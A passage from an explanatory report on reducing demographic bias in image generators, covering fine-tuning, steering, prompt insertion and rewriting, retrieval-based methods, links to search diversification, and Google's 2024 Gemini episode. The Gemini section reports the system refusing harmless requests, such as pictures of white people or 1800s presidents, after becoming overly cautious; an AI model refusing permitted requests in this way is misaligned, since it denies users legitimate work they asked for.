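Balancing one trait can also disturb another. When Shen and colleagues balanced only race, the gender gap widened from 0.67 to 0.74. When they balanced gender and race, the share of people who looked about 40 or older fell from 20 to 15 per cent. They then set a target of 25 per cent for that share and reached 24.8 per cent without losing the other gains. A developer who measured only the balanced traits would have missed the first two shifts. The age target applied to every occupation, so it called for three-quarters of generated senators to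 look under 40, although few real senators are that young.

The changes reduced the race gap much less for naturally worded prompts than for prompts in the style used in training. The gap fell from 0.42 to 0.09 for training-style prompts, but only from 0.39 to 0.30 for 40 prompts with more natural wording, such as a request for an oil painting of a philosopher reading.

Results also depend on which part of the model the developer trains. Training the network that draws the picture sometimes damaged skin texture, and produced some faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but people would see as the other. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend training the parts that process language. Placing just five learned "words" before the prompt cut the gender gap to 0.24.

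This means fine-tuning takes much less computation than full retraining, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *FairFlow* that a company would still need to store a separate version of the model for each target. Users of a hosted product again see only the pictures. People who run Stable Diffusion themselves can leave out Shen and colleagues' changes, because they were published as add-ons.

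### Steering while the picture forms

*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) leaves the model unchanged and intervenes while it turns noise into a picture. At each step, a diffusion model estimates what noise to remove, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt. Fair Diffusion adds estimates for phrases such as "female person" and "male person", then pushes the picture towards one and away from the other, choosing the direction at random. With equal odds, about half of the pictures should show women, but a developer can also set other odds, such as 70/30.

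The system can use a lookup table to recognise prompts that need steering, such as those that mention a firefighter. It leaves the user's text and most of the picture's composition unchanged. Friedrich and colleagues tested 150 occupations in two groups, those that had leaned male and those that had leaned female. In both groups, the median share of women moved to within four percentage points of half. "Dishwasher" was an exception because the training pictures mostly showed the machine, the same problem Kay and colleagues had found in image search.

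Friedrich and colleagues also compared Stable Diffusion's output with 1.8 million pictures from its training data. The output was further from an even split than the training pictures for 56 per cent of occupations, about as far for 22 per cent and closer for the other 22 per cent. Even perfectly balanced training data might therefore not produce balanced output.

Steering adds some computation to every picture and requires access to the model's internals. Shen and colleagues point out that a lookup table also misses any occupation that isn't on it. Friedrich and colleagues got unreliable results when they tried to steer towards nonbinary people, and they warn that someone could use the technique to increase a bias. They wanted users to write the table themselves. If a company writes it instead, steering is even harder for users to detect than an altered prompt, because it adds no words that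 could show up in a picture.

Many steering methods don't work on newer generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, which process text and picture together in the same layers. To find the layers that strongly influence the picture, Chen and colleagues ran a generator on two prompts from the same starting noise and copied one layer's output from the second run into the first. Only a few layers, when copied this way, made the first picture resemble the second. FairFlow applies a learned adjustment at those layers for part of the generation process, which adds almost no running time.

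Researchers have made more progress on getting generators to hit a target mix than on justifying the target. *FairGen* (2025) describes a method that can hold any preset mix, but explicitly leaves the question of which mix is fair out of scope. *Debias Anything* (2026) aims for equal shares of every value of each trait, so half of the people in some of its tests should be wearing glasses. That is a reasonable test of control, but not a realistic picture of society. Its text-to-image tests also use Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, so they provide little evidence about current commercial generators.

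### The words added to DALL·E 2 prompts

The simplest way to get a picture of a woman is to put "woman" in the prompt. In July 2022, after early users flagged biased pictures, OpenAI announced a new technique for DALL·E 2 that applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. The company did not explain what the technique did.

Users soon worked out that DALL·E 2 was adding words to some prompts, according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022). Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", and DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman with a sign that read "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

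The obvious explanation was that the system had added these words to the end of the prompt and the model had treated them as the sign's text. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated pictures rarely contained coherent text unless it was in the prompt, which made a coincidence unlikely.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI had only hinted at this target distribution in its announcement. It declined to give New Scientist access for its own tests, so the magazine couldn't check whether the pictures matched the weights. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute criticized the secrecy. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a "sticking plaster" that made the system seem less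 biased without addressing the social causes.

The "12 times more likely" figure in OpenAI's announcement measures users' impressions, not the share of any group, such as women among the CEOs pictured. If it compares two percentages, at most 8.3 per cent of users called the pictures diverse before the change, because 12 times any higher figure would exceed 100 per cent. The rise could have been from 1 to 12 per cent or from 8 to 96 per cent. OpenAI also did not say how many users took part or how many pictures each saw.

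Adding a word to the prompt takes almost no effort and works with any generator that follows prompts. DALL·E 2 users saw their own prompt and the finished image but not the added words, except when those words appeared on a sign in the image.

### How far random insertion moves the mix

Suppose a generator shows women in a share *p* of its pictures when the prompt doesn't mention gender. The system adds a gender word to a share *q* of these prompts, and the word is "woman" in a share *t* of those cases. If the generator always follows the word, women's share of all the pictures is:

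(1 − *q*)*p* + *qt*

The first term covers the prompts that the system leaves alone, and the second covers those it changes. For CEOs, let *p* be 5 per cent, *q* 80 per cent and *t* 50 per cent. The unchanged prompts contribute 0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point and the changed ones 0.8 × 50 = 40, so the share of women rises from 5 to 41 per cent. It stays below half because a fifth of the prompts still get the old default. The system may leave these prompts alone because it doesn't recognise that they describe a person of unstated gender.

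The table adds nurses, with an assumed default of 95 per cent women, and keeps *t* at 50 per cent.

| Prompts changed (*q*) | Women among CEOs | Women among nurses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% | 90 points |
| 50% | 27.5% | 72.5% | 45 points |
| 80% | 41% | 59% | 18 points |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The difference between the two jobs is proportional to 1 − *q*, whatever *t* is. At *q* = 80 per cent, using "woman" for about 61 per cent of the added words would give 50 per cent women among CEOs but 68 per cent among nurses. To correct both, a developer would need to know the default for each job or catch every prompt.

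The formula also assumes that the generator always follows the prompt. If only 90 per cent of the prompts with "woman" produced a woman, the CEO figure would fall from 41 to 37 per cent. Different rules can also give the same result. Changing 90 per cent of prompts with a 45 per cent target yields 41 per cent women too, so the pictures alone aren't enough to identify which rule a company uses.

### Asking a language model to vary the people

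In October 2023, OpenAI made this step part of ChatGPT's prompt revision for DALL·E 3. An early trial had produced mainly pictures of people who looked white, young and female, so the company tuned its instructions to ChatGPT to get more varied descriptions of people. The system card describes these instructions but doesn't quote them.

The company tested whether the system added gender and race to the prompts that needed them, and in what proportions. It also tried passing the prompt through a second language model:

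| Instructions to ChatGPT | Second rewriting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | None | 60.8 |
| Tuned | None | 64.0 |
| Untuned | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 |
| Untuned | GPT-4 | 71.6 |
| Tuned | GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Tuned | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. On this scale, it gave up about four-fifths of the available improvement to avoid a second rewriting. The scores combine several tasks and are meaningful only in comparison with each other, so they don't show how often any group appeared in the pictures.

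The rewriting also caused errors that a count of people wouldn't catch. It added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens in a scene of tiny potato kings in a palace. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the background as well as the man. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him tended to look Asian too, although "African" had no such effect. A rewriter can also add cultural stereotypes or put people into historical scenes where they don't belong.

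DALL·E 3 was more open than DALL·E 2 in that outsiders such as Baum and Villasenor could read the revised prompts, but they could not see the instructions behind the revisions.

OpenAI chose how to weight the mix of people in DALL·E 2's images. When a language model is instead told to vary the people in a prompt, the language model largely determines the mix, and it may have its own bias. The language models that Zheng and colleagues tested invented mostly female CEOs, so using one to rewrite prompts could replace an excess of male CEOs with an excess of female ones.

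In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well DALL·E 3 followed a request for a particular mix. They asked for pictures to go with 200 invented headlines about career success, none of which mentioned a name, race or gender. All but three of the pictures showed men, and about 90 per cent of the men were white. OpenAI had launched DALL·E 3 with its tuned instructions, but they seem to have done little for this kind of request.

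Offering the model a choice between "male" and "female" produced 29 per cent women, and asking for half of each produced 44 per cent. With 200 pictures, the margin of error is about 7 points, so 44 per cent is compatible with an even split but 29 per cent is not. By then, Bonna and colleagues had also started asking for a photograph of one person facing forward, so the new gender options may not explain the whole rise from 1.5 per cent. Offering a list of races without mentioning gender produced 46 per cent women, which suggests that almost any mention of variety moved the model away from its default.

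To get an exact result, Bonna and colleagues added a counting loop. It starts with a quota for each group, subtracts one from the matching quota after each picture, and instructs the model to stop using a group once its quota is full. In a test with a target of 90 per cent women, 50 pictures showed 45 women and 5 men. The method suits a newspaper editor who wants a varied set to choose from, but it doesn't help a user who asks for one picture unless the company keeps count across users.

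The loop worked less well for skin tone. Even with a target heavily skewed towards light skin, DALL·E 3 didn't produce any of the four palest tones on the Monk scale. When the loop balanced nine racial categories instead, the skin tones were all medium brown. These tests used only 50 pictures each, but they illustrate that no prompt method can get an image model to produce what it is unable to draw.

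Some of the pictures would have counted as diverse in a tally of skin tones but still showed a stereotype. When Bonna and colleagues first supplied lists of races and genders, 93 of 200 pictures had two panels, showing a person before and after success. In 14 of those 93, the person's skin tone changed, and it always became lighter with success.

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* describes prompt changes as a superficial patch, because the biased associations stay in the model. Those associations are a serious problem for a business that uses the model without the prompt-rewriting step. For people who only use the chat product, how reliably the patch is applied matters more.

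### When the language model adds to the bias

Using a language model to process prompts may make the imbalance worse. In *Aligned but Stereotypical*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four generators that do this with four that use a simpler text encoder. They wrote 1,024 prompts, from bare occupations such as "a botanist" to long descriptions, and generated ten pictures for each. Their bias score ranges from 0, when the people are spread evenly over every category of a trait such as gender, age or ethnicity, to 1, when they are all in one category. The score excludes any trait that the prompt specifies.

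The generators with language models had higher bias scores at every level of detail, but also matched the prompts more closely. Naming one trait tended to increase the imbalance in the others. For instance, "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. Adding gender words to prompts could therefore increase the number of women in the pictures while reducing the variety among them.

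The comparison doesn't prove that language models cause the extra bias, since the eight generators also differ in their training data and design. Park and colleagues tested one possible cause more directly by removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the language model how to interpret requests. Gender associations in the processed text became weaker, but the average bias score fell only from 0.902 to 0.890 for the generator Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5. The system prompt therefore explains little of the imbalance in the pictures.

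The scores are high partly because Park and colleagues aim for equal shares across three gender categories. A generator that drew equal numbers of women and men and nobody in the third category would still score about 0.5. Ten pictures also can't be divided evenly among seven ethnicities. Differences between the scores are therefore more informative than their levels.

The proposed remedy, FairPro, replaces the standing instructions with new ones for each request. The language model first considers which stereotypes the request is likely to trigger, then writes instructions that keep the traits the user specified and vary the rest. Park and colleagues compared this with simpler changes, using prompts that named only an occupation:

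| Change | Bias, Qwen-Image | Bias, SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No standing instructions | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| User's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

A fixed instruction to be fair made both generators slightly more biased. FairPro did better than the alternatives, but the output remained heavily skewed, and across the full set of prompts FairPro barely changed the scores for age. It increased computing time by 5 per cent for Qwen-Image and 23 per cent for SANA 1.5, and hardly affected how well the generators followed prompts on a general test. It does not change the user's prompt, so there is no revised prompt to read.

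The rewriting in this test was vague, so these results don't necessarily contradict the case for adding words. One example turned "a doctor" into "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", without naming any of the doctor's traits. Shen and colleagues got a similar result with an older method that appends a general statement, such as that anyone can be a lawyer irrespective of gender. It reduced the gender gap they measured only from 0.67 to 0.56. Generators respond much more reliably to a named trait than to a general appeal for fairness, so a developer who uses a language model to rewrite prompts should check that it writes the traits into them.

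### OpenAI's image systems since 2025

OpenAI's own tests suggest that the GPT-4o image generator, which followed DALL·E 3 in March 2025, was not adding gender words at random on any large scale. If a system added a gender word to just a fifth of prompts, choosing male or female with equal odds, at least 88 per cent of sets of 20 pictures would include both women and men, even for a job that the generator otherwise always drew as one gender. In the tests, only 46 per cent of the sets for individuals included both. DALL·E 3 scored lower still, which fits the weak results Bonna and colleagues found.

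ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, lets the language model decide more. OpenAI says that in thinking mode the system can research and plan a picture from a basic prompt. The system card covers attempts to produce prohibited images and dangerous biological information. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, covers similar topics and adds cybersecurity. Neither card reports the gender, race or skin tone of the people in the pictures, or mentions an instruction to vary them. OpenAI may still use such an instruction, since the cards don't include the system's full instructions.

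## Which methods came from search and which were invented afresh

The people who build and audit image generators adopted much of search researchers' approach to measuring who appears in pictures. There is much less evidence that they adopted search companies' methods for changing who appears.

A method that moved from search to generation could leave a record such as a shared tool, a citation, a person who worked on both, or a company's own statement. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because engineers with similar problems often arrive at similar answers. The table calls a link documented if a record ties the method to earlier work on search, plausible if the methods or staff match but there is no record of borrowing, and unsupported if the records contain no evidence of a link or suggest a different origin.

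| Candidate | Grade |
|---|---|
| Occupation queries as test prompts | Documented |
| Workforce baselines | Documented for outside audits, unsupported for Google's own test |
| Monk skin-tone scale | Documented, but only as a measure |
| CLIP-type models | Documented as a shared tool, unsupported as a fairness method |
| Balanced retrieval inside an image generator | Plausible |
| Fair ranking of a text generator's sources | Plausible |
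| Adding words to prompts | Unsupported |

### Occupation queries and workforce figures

The clearest example of a method that came from search is a list of jobs. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, by Ranjita Naik and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft, states that its occupation prompts largely match the list in *An Image of Society*, an earlier study of image search by Metaxa and colleagues. Naik and Nushi also reused the search auditors' baseline of US labour figures, and for five jobs they added Google's image results from 2020 as a second comparison.

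Like audits of search, Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) examines pictures of people by occupation, but it compares the results with those of Imagen 2 rather than with any workforce. The test used 100 pictures for each of 140 professions. Women made up 36 per cent of the people whose gender a classifier could judge confidently, up from 30 per cent for Imagen 2. The report cites three audits of generators as precedents for profession prompts and no audits of search, so any influence from search probably reached Google indirectly.

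According to The Decoder, DALL·E 3's standing instructions also singled out professions as an area of traditional bias. OpenAI may have taken this focus from researchers, who had tested occupations for years, or arrived at it independently, since stereotypes about jobs are much older than image search.

Another of Google's measures has a closer parallel in its search work. *Imagen 3* reports the share of prompts for which every picture falls into the same category. The share of prompts that produced only one perceived gender fell from 50 per cent with Imagen 2 to 15 per cent with Imagen 3, although women's overall share rose only from 32.7 to 37.5 per cent. The first figure can change much more than the second because a single woman among many men makes a prompt count as mixed.

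In 2022, Tulsee Doshi, a Google product head, told Fast Company Middle East that the company was trying to identify searches whose results showed only a few skin tones and diversify those results. Doshi later advised the Imagen 3 project, so a link between the two efforts is plausible. Google's measure for generated images is less demanding than Pinterest's, which required all four of its skin-tone ranges to appear. Google counts a prompt as mixed if at least two of its four bands appear.

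### The Monk scale

Google's own documents show that it used the Monk scale in search and then in image generation. When it released the scale in May 2022, Google added an option to filter make-up searches in Google Images by skin tone. It also began showing a greater range of skin tones in broad searches about people, and said it would later use the scale in ranking. Axios' *Google adopts more inclusive skin tone model* (2022) also listed the make-up option among the scale's first uses. Two years later, Google used the scale to classify the people in Imagen 3's pictures.

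Search was only one of the scale's first uses, though. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, had studied skin tone and colourism for more than ten years. Google introduced his scale in photo filters and face detection tests at about the same time as in Search, so the Imagen team may have taken it from the company's general toolkit rather than from Search.

The skin-tone scale also had fewer uses in the generator than in search. Google Images based a user control on it, and Google planned to use it in ranking. The Imagen 3 report uses it only to describe the output. Nizam and Davis observe that researchers often use skin-tone scales for measurement but less often build them into the generation process.

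### Models that connect words and pictures

OpenAI's CLIP was trained on captioned pictures to represent words and images in the same numerical space, so a photograph of a bride is close to the word "bride". A search system can use such a model to find the pictures nearest to a query, and image generators such as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion use one to interpret prompts.

Using CLIP in both search and generation doesn't transfer a fairness method from one field to the other, but it can give both the same bias. Balestri cites research in which CLIP tended to match the plain label "person" to white and male faces, and labels that mention race or gender to others. A search engine and a generator that both use CLIP could therefore favour the same people, even if neither developer copied the other.

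In *Generalized People Diversity* (2024), Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues at Google tried to correct a model of this kind for image ranking. They began with CoCa, which represents each picture or phrase as 1,408 numbers. They gave it phrases that combined a noun with a trait, such as "Buddhist" with "bride", and found the 12 directions along which the phrases' representations varied most. They then removed differences that came from the background and adjusted the distances between pictures using 30,000 sets of three, in which people had picked out the person who looked most different. Finally, they used MMR to choose nine pictures out of 100.

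They tested the method on Google results for 96 occupations, a dataset they trace to Kay and colleagues. Raters judged the new selections more diverse than the originals more often than they judged them less diverse, by a margin of 57 percentage points. The margin was 31 points for a method that used only skin tone and gender. With unadjusted CoCa, raters more often judged the selections less diverse, by 31 points, because it favoured pictures that looked different whether or not the people in them did. Karako and Manggala had found a similar problem with ordinary MMR.

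Srinivasan and colleagues say that future work could adapt their method to generated pictures. *Imagen 3* cites their paper, but only when promising further research on varying the people in its pictures. The citation shows that Google's team knew of this ranking research, but it doesn't show that they used the method.

In *Generating and Controlling Diversity in Image Search*, Tanjim, Sinha and colleagues at Adobe (2022) noted that a query such as "male Asian administrative assistant" may produce few results. They proposed generating pictures with the desired combination of traits. The problem came from search, but the remedy went beyond search ranking, which can only reorder existing pictures.

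### Putting a search inside an image generator

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up outside material and uses it to produce its output. Shrestha, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *FairRAG*, gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a collection of about 331,000 photographs to consult. For a prompt such as "Photo of an engineer", their system works as follows:

1. It adds "with any age, gender, skin tone" to the search query and uses CLIP to find the 250 closest photographs.
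2. It selects 20 of them, favouring groups that are rare among the candidates.
3. A small trained layer converts each selected photograph into something like an extra word in the prompt.
4. The generator makes one picture from each photograph, with an instruction to use the age, gender and skin tone of the person in it.

In the selection step, each combination of age, gender and skin tone found among the candidates gets this weight:

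*w* = 1 / Σ (*m* / *n*)

The sum runs over the three traits. For each trait, *m* is the number of different combinations that share the group's value for that trait, and *n* is the number of values the trait can take. A simpler example has two genders and three skin tones, with candidates who include men of all three tones but only light-skinned women. The women's weight is 1/(1/2 + 2/3) ≈ 0.86. Light-skinned men get 1/(3/2 + 2/3) ≈ 0.46, and the other two groups of men get about 0.55 each. If the system draws groups in proportion to these weights, about 36 per cent of selected photographs will show women, compared with 25 per cent if it drew all four groups equally. The rule favours women but, unlike LinkedIn's minimum-count rule, doesn't guarantee them a share.

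Shrestha and colleagues tested 80 professions with 20 pictures each. Their score is 0 when everyone falls into one group and 1 when people are spread evenly across all groups.

| Method | Age | Gender | Skin tone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.220 | 0.273 | 0.224 | 0.188 |
| Traits written into the prompt | 0.426 | 0.766 | 0.334 | 0.341 |
| Retrieval without the fairness steps | 0.417 | 0.582 | 0.439 | 0.374 |
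| FairRAG | 0.559 | 0.800 | 0.416 | 0.438 |

Retrieving photographs, without the fairness steps, produced about three-quarters of the improvement in the combined score. The fairness steps produced the rest but slightly reduced the variety of skin tones. Shrestha and colleagues had trained the small layer on a balanced mix of people, which helped even the version without those steps. For gender alone, writing traits into the prompt worked almost as well as FairRAG.

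The combined scores look low partly because 20 pictures can't cover 120 combinations of age, gender and skin tone, which limits the score to about 0.63. Some errors may also not show up in the scores, since CLIP both finds the photographs and labels the gender of the people in the finished pictures. The extra steps raised the time per picture only from 2.8 to 3 seconds.

FairRAG closely resembles the systems at Pinterest and LinkedIn, which also fetch a large set of candidates and then rebalance it. It has a similar limit. The selected photographs had a combined score of 0.478, and the generated pictures scored slightly lower. But none of the paper's 45 references is about fair ranking. Shrestha and colleagues may have known the search methods without citing them or reached the same design independently.

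### Choosing sources for a text generator

Some text generators search for documents before they answer. If such a system reads only the top five results, the sixth has no influence on the answer. Authors from one group could write 30 per cent of the relevant documents but none of the top five, just because their relevance scores are slightly lower.

Retrieving documents for a language model to use in its answer is an ordinary search, so a developer could apply LinkedIn's rule to it unchanged, or vary the selection between answers as Singh and Joachims proposed for rankings. The developer would need a new estimate of exposure, because the usual weights describe how people read down a page, and a language model may use its sources differently. Fair ranking would also benefit the people who wrote the documents, not necessarily the people described in the answer, since a balanced set of writers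 could still all describe chief executives as men.

It is plausible that these methods came from search, because they fit so well here. But the fact that they would work is not evidence that a particular company uses them.

### People who worked on both

Prabhakar Raghavan oversaw Google Search and its advertising business when he signed the 2024 explanation of Gemini's errors, as Gizmodo noted. This is weak evidence that search methods shaped Gemini, because one executive can be responsible for two products whose engineers share no methods, and Raghavan himself described the Gemini app as separate from Search.

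Doshi's career is a better link between search and generative AI. UrbanGeekz (2022) gave her title as head of product for AI and product inclusion in Search, while Axios placed her on Google's responsible AI and product inclusion team. Google says she was head of product for responsible AI for five years before she took charge of product for the Gemini model. By 2026, she was a product vice-president at Google DeepMind (Fast Company Middle East, *Google DeepMind's Tulsee Doshi says AI's next phase depends on user trust*, 2026). She worked on skin tone in search and later on generative products, but these sources don't show which methods she brought with her.

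The strongest evidence is an overlap in researchers. *Generalized People Diversity* has eight authors, and three of them, Hansa Srinivasan, Candice Schumann and Susanna Ricco, are also listed as contributors in the Imagen 3 paper, Srinivasan as a core contributor. Both papers date from 2024, so the three may have worked on ranking and generation at the same time. A fourth author, Alex Beutel, gave OpenAI as his affiliation. He could have brought knowledge of fair ranking to OpenAI, but the paper does not describe his work there.

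Tech Brew (2023) reported that Dominique Mungin of Google's product inclusion team had worked on the Monk skin-tone scale and was turning to bias in image generation. Her inclusion work had spanned the company, so her career links image generation to skin-tone work more than to search.

### Adding words to prompts

The search method closest to prompt insertion is query expansion, in which a search engine adds words to a query. Naik and Nushi make this comparison, noting that web search engines commonly use expansion to diversify results. Prompt insertion has no direct counterpart in re-ranking.

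A search engine that adds "female" to "announcer" finds pictures that already exist, and it can mix them with results for the original query. With the same word added, a generator has to draw the female announcer and may do so badly, a problem search companies had no reason to test for. Naik and Nushi found that pictures generally looked less like real photographs when the prompt named the gender that the model seldom drew for that job.

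The references in the DALL·E 3 system card are also evidence against an origin in search. None of the 34 is about fairness in search ranking. The only one on image retrieval concerns landmarks, and OpenAI cites it in a discussion of users who ask for "red liquid" to get pictures of blood. When OpenAI compares its prompt rewriting with earlier work, it cites research on image editing and on chatbots that use image tools. Its engineers may still have known about query expansion, since a system card is not a full history of a product, but the available evidence suggests that they developed prompt insertion independently.

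### What generator companies left behind

Search companies limited diversification to certain kinds of query. Pinterest began with fashion and beauty, and Google's 2022 changes covered make-up searches and broad searches about people. Karako and Manggala thought that someone looking for all the photos of their sister would probably need no fairness adjustment.

OpenAI also set a condition, but it was based on how detailed the prompt was, not on what the picture was for. It rewrote a DALL·E 3 prompt only if the prompt left too much unspecified, so a vague request for a historical scene could qualify as easily as one for a stock photo. Google's tuning of Gemini was even less selective. Raghavan wrote that it "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

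Generator companies also published much less about the effect on users. Pinterest and LinkedIn compared people who received diversified results with people who didn't. OpenAI states that its analysis of bias in DALL·E 3 covers only generation, not how people use the pictures. For *Imagen 3*, Google asked people which pictures they preferred and how well each matched its prompt. To test fairness, it counted who appeared and looked for misrepresentation, but its report gives no results on how diversification affected users. The companies may have run other tests in private.

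A company could test an image generator with the kind of experiment that Pinterest ran, by turning prompt insertion off for a random half of its users and comparing how often each half keeps a picture, edits it or asks for another. If users with prompt insertion kept asking for replacements, the company would learn that it was adding people they didn't want, which it couldn't learn by counting faces.

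## Deciding when a picture should not be diversified

Pinterest could confine diversification to fashion, beauty and weddings because a program can recognise those categories fairly easily. An image generator gets requests for CEOs, popes and characters from novels through the same text box, so its developer needs a way to tell which requests leave room for variety. The two possible errors are under-diversification, which means showing fewer kinds of people than the request leaves open, such as only male CEOs, and over-diversification, which means showing kinds of people that the request or historical facts rule out, such as female popes.

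### Traits that a request leaves open or fixes

A request for a picture can leave a trait open, specify it through the meaning of a word, or imply it through a fact about the world. For example, "CEO" leaves a person's sex open, while "actress" means a woman. "Pope" doesn't mention sex, but it implies a man because only baptized men can hold the office.

A request can determine one trait and leave another open. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) noted that several of the cardinals who might succeed Pope Francis were Black men from African countries. So a request for "a pope" determines the sex but not the race, unless the user means a particular pope.

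| Request | Sex | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| A CEO | Open | Open |
| An actress | Fixed in words | Open |
| A Black teacher | Open | Fixed in words |
| A pope | Fixed by fact | Open |
| A signer of the US Declaration of Independence | Fixed by fact | Fixed by fact |
| A female pope | Fixed in words | Open |

A fact is a reason not to diversify a trait only if it rules out the alternatives. Two-thirds of US chief executives are men, which may help a developer choose a target for the share of men in its pictures, but doesn't make a picture of a female CEO wrong. Whether a fact rules out the alternatives can depend on the period. Every US president in the 1800s was a man, so a picture of one should show a man, but a picture of a future president could show a woman.

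The last row of the table suggests that a system should follow the user's words first, since someone may want a female pope for a novel's cover. It should then use facts to settle any traits it can that the prompt leaves out, and apply the target distribution only to the rest. OpenAI's 2022 technique for DALL·E 2 included the first step, because it applied only when a prompt specified no race or gender. OpenAI's description of the technique did not mention checking facts.

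### What happened with Gemini

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people in early February 2024. According to Slashdot's *Google Admits Gemini Is 'Missing the Mark' With Image Generation*, the post that first drew attention to the problem showed requests for Australian, American, British and German women, all of which produced women with darker skin. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, pointed out that these pictures weren't incorrect. Each could show a real citizen, so the problem was the pattern across them.

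Other results contradicted the historical record. A request for a Founding Father of America produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. A request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. The Verge reported pictures that showed 1940s German soldiers as racially diverse.

Gemini also refused many requests. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reported that Gemini often did not fulfill requests for pictures of white people, which led critics to accuse Google of anti-white bias. It would not show a reporter at The Verge an American president from the 1800s. It drew Vikings for that reporter but refused a colleague's request for them.

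Nobody outside Google knows how common these errors were, because the public examples were the striking ones that users chose to share. The Washington Post's reporter made six requests that didn't specify race, including one for a teacher and one for an influencer, and got white people each time. Six requests are also too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that Gemini added too little diversity to some open requests while adding too much to requests with fixed traits.

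On Wednesday 21 February, Google admitted that Gemini was "missing the mark", and the next day it paused the tool's ability to generate images of people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes Krawczyk, who distinguished open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, from historical ones, which have "more nuance to them".

On Friday, Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it misclassified them as sensitive. The first cause explains the images of the Founding Fathers. The second may explain why Gemini refused some requests for pictures of white people, even though the user had specified whom to show.

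Raghavan didn't explain how the tuning worked, and Google declined to answer The Washington Post's questions. Margaret Mitchell, who formerly co-led Google's work on AI ethics, told the newspaper that Google might have added ethnic terms to prompts, or might have generated, say, ten pictures and moved those showing people with darker skin into the four that users saw. The second method would be re-ranking applied to generated pictures. It seems less likely to explain the Founding Fathers pictures, because re-ranking could only have promoted a man in a Native American headdress if the model had already generated one.

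On 27 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias". *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) published the note in full. Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more thorough testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Albergotti thought the fault lay in the safeguards around the model and could be fixed, and that nobody at Google had set out to depict the pope as a woman.

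NPR reported that Google planned to relaunch the feature within weeks, but it took six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the return to 28 August. Google announced in *New in Gemini* that paying subscribers would get it first, in English, with a new model, Imagen 3. Google cited technical improvements and better tests, and continued to bar photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of minors. It did not explain how the new version would decide when to show a range of people. Tess Ryan reported that free users began to get the feature in February 2025.

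Google has since encouraged historical requests. *Users of all ages can now generate images in the Gemini app* (2025), which announced image generation for younger users of Google Workspace accounts, suggests that a student might ask for a picture of a public square in ancient Rome.

Meta made the same mistake as Google. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's image generator also drew criticism for showing racially diverse Founding Fathers.

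### Why random insertion produces female popes

A gender-insertion setting that is reasonable for CEOs goes wrong for popes. In the example from the section on changing a generator's output, the system added a gender word to 80 per cent of prompts and chose "woman" half of the time, which raised women's share of CEOs from 5 to 41 per cent. Suppose the generator never draws a female pope by default. The same insertion formula then gives 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 50 = 40 per cent women among the popes. If the system draws four pictures independently for each request, about 87 per cent of users who ask for a pope will see at least one woman.

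Changing a different share of prompts can't solve this. Changing only 10 per cent would cut female popes to 5 per cent, but it would leave women at 9.5 per cent of CEOs. To get both right, the system has to treat requests for popes and CEOs differently.

DALL·E 3 apparently decided when to diversify a picture by the wording of the request. When Baum and Villasenor asked for "a group of rich people" in spring 2024, the revised prompt specified a "diverse group", but when they asked for "rich people", it didn't mention diversity. Both requests leave the same traits open, so a trigger like this misses some requests that need variety. It would presumably also call for diversity in "a group of popes", although Baum and Villasenor didn't test that.

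### How much historical accuracy diversification costs

Wan, Wu and colleagues measured this loss in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), using DoFaiR, a benchmark of 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a group of people in a historical event and records which races or genders took part and which predominated. The language model GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled them using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93 per cent of the labels correct.

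The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for the faces of each group, with and without an added instruction such as "from diverse racial groups". The program FairFace sorted the faces into seven racial categories and two genders. If only white people took part in an event and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, the picture is right about five of the seven racial categories. Its accuracy is therefore 71 per cent, and it has two extra groups.

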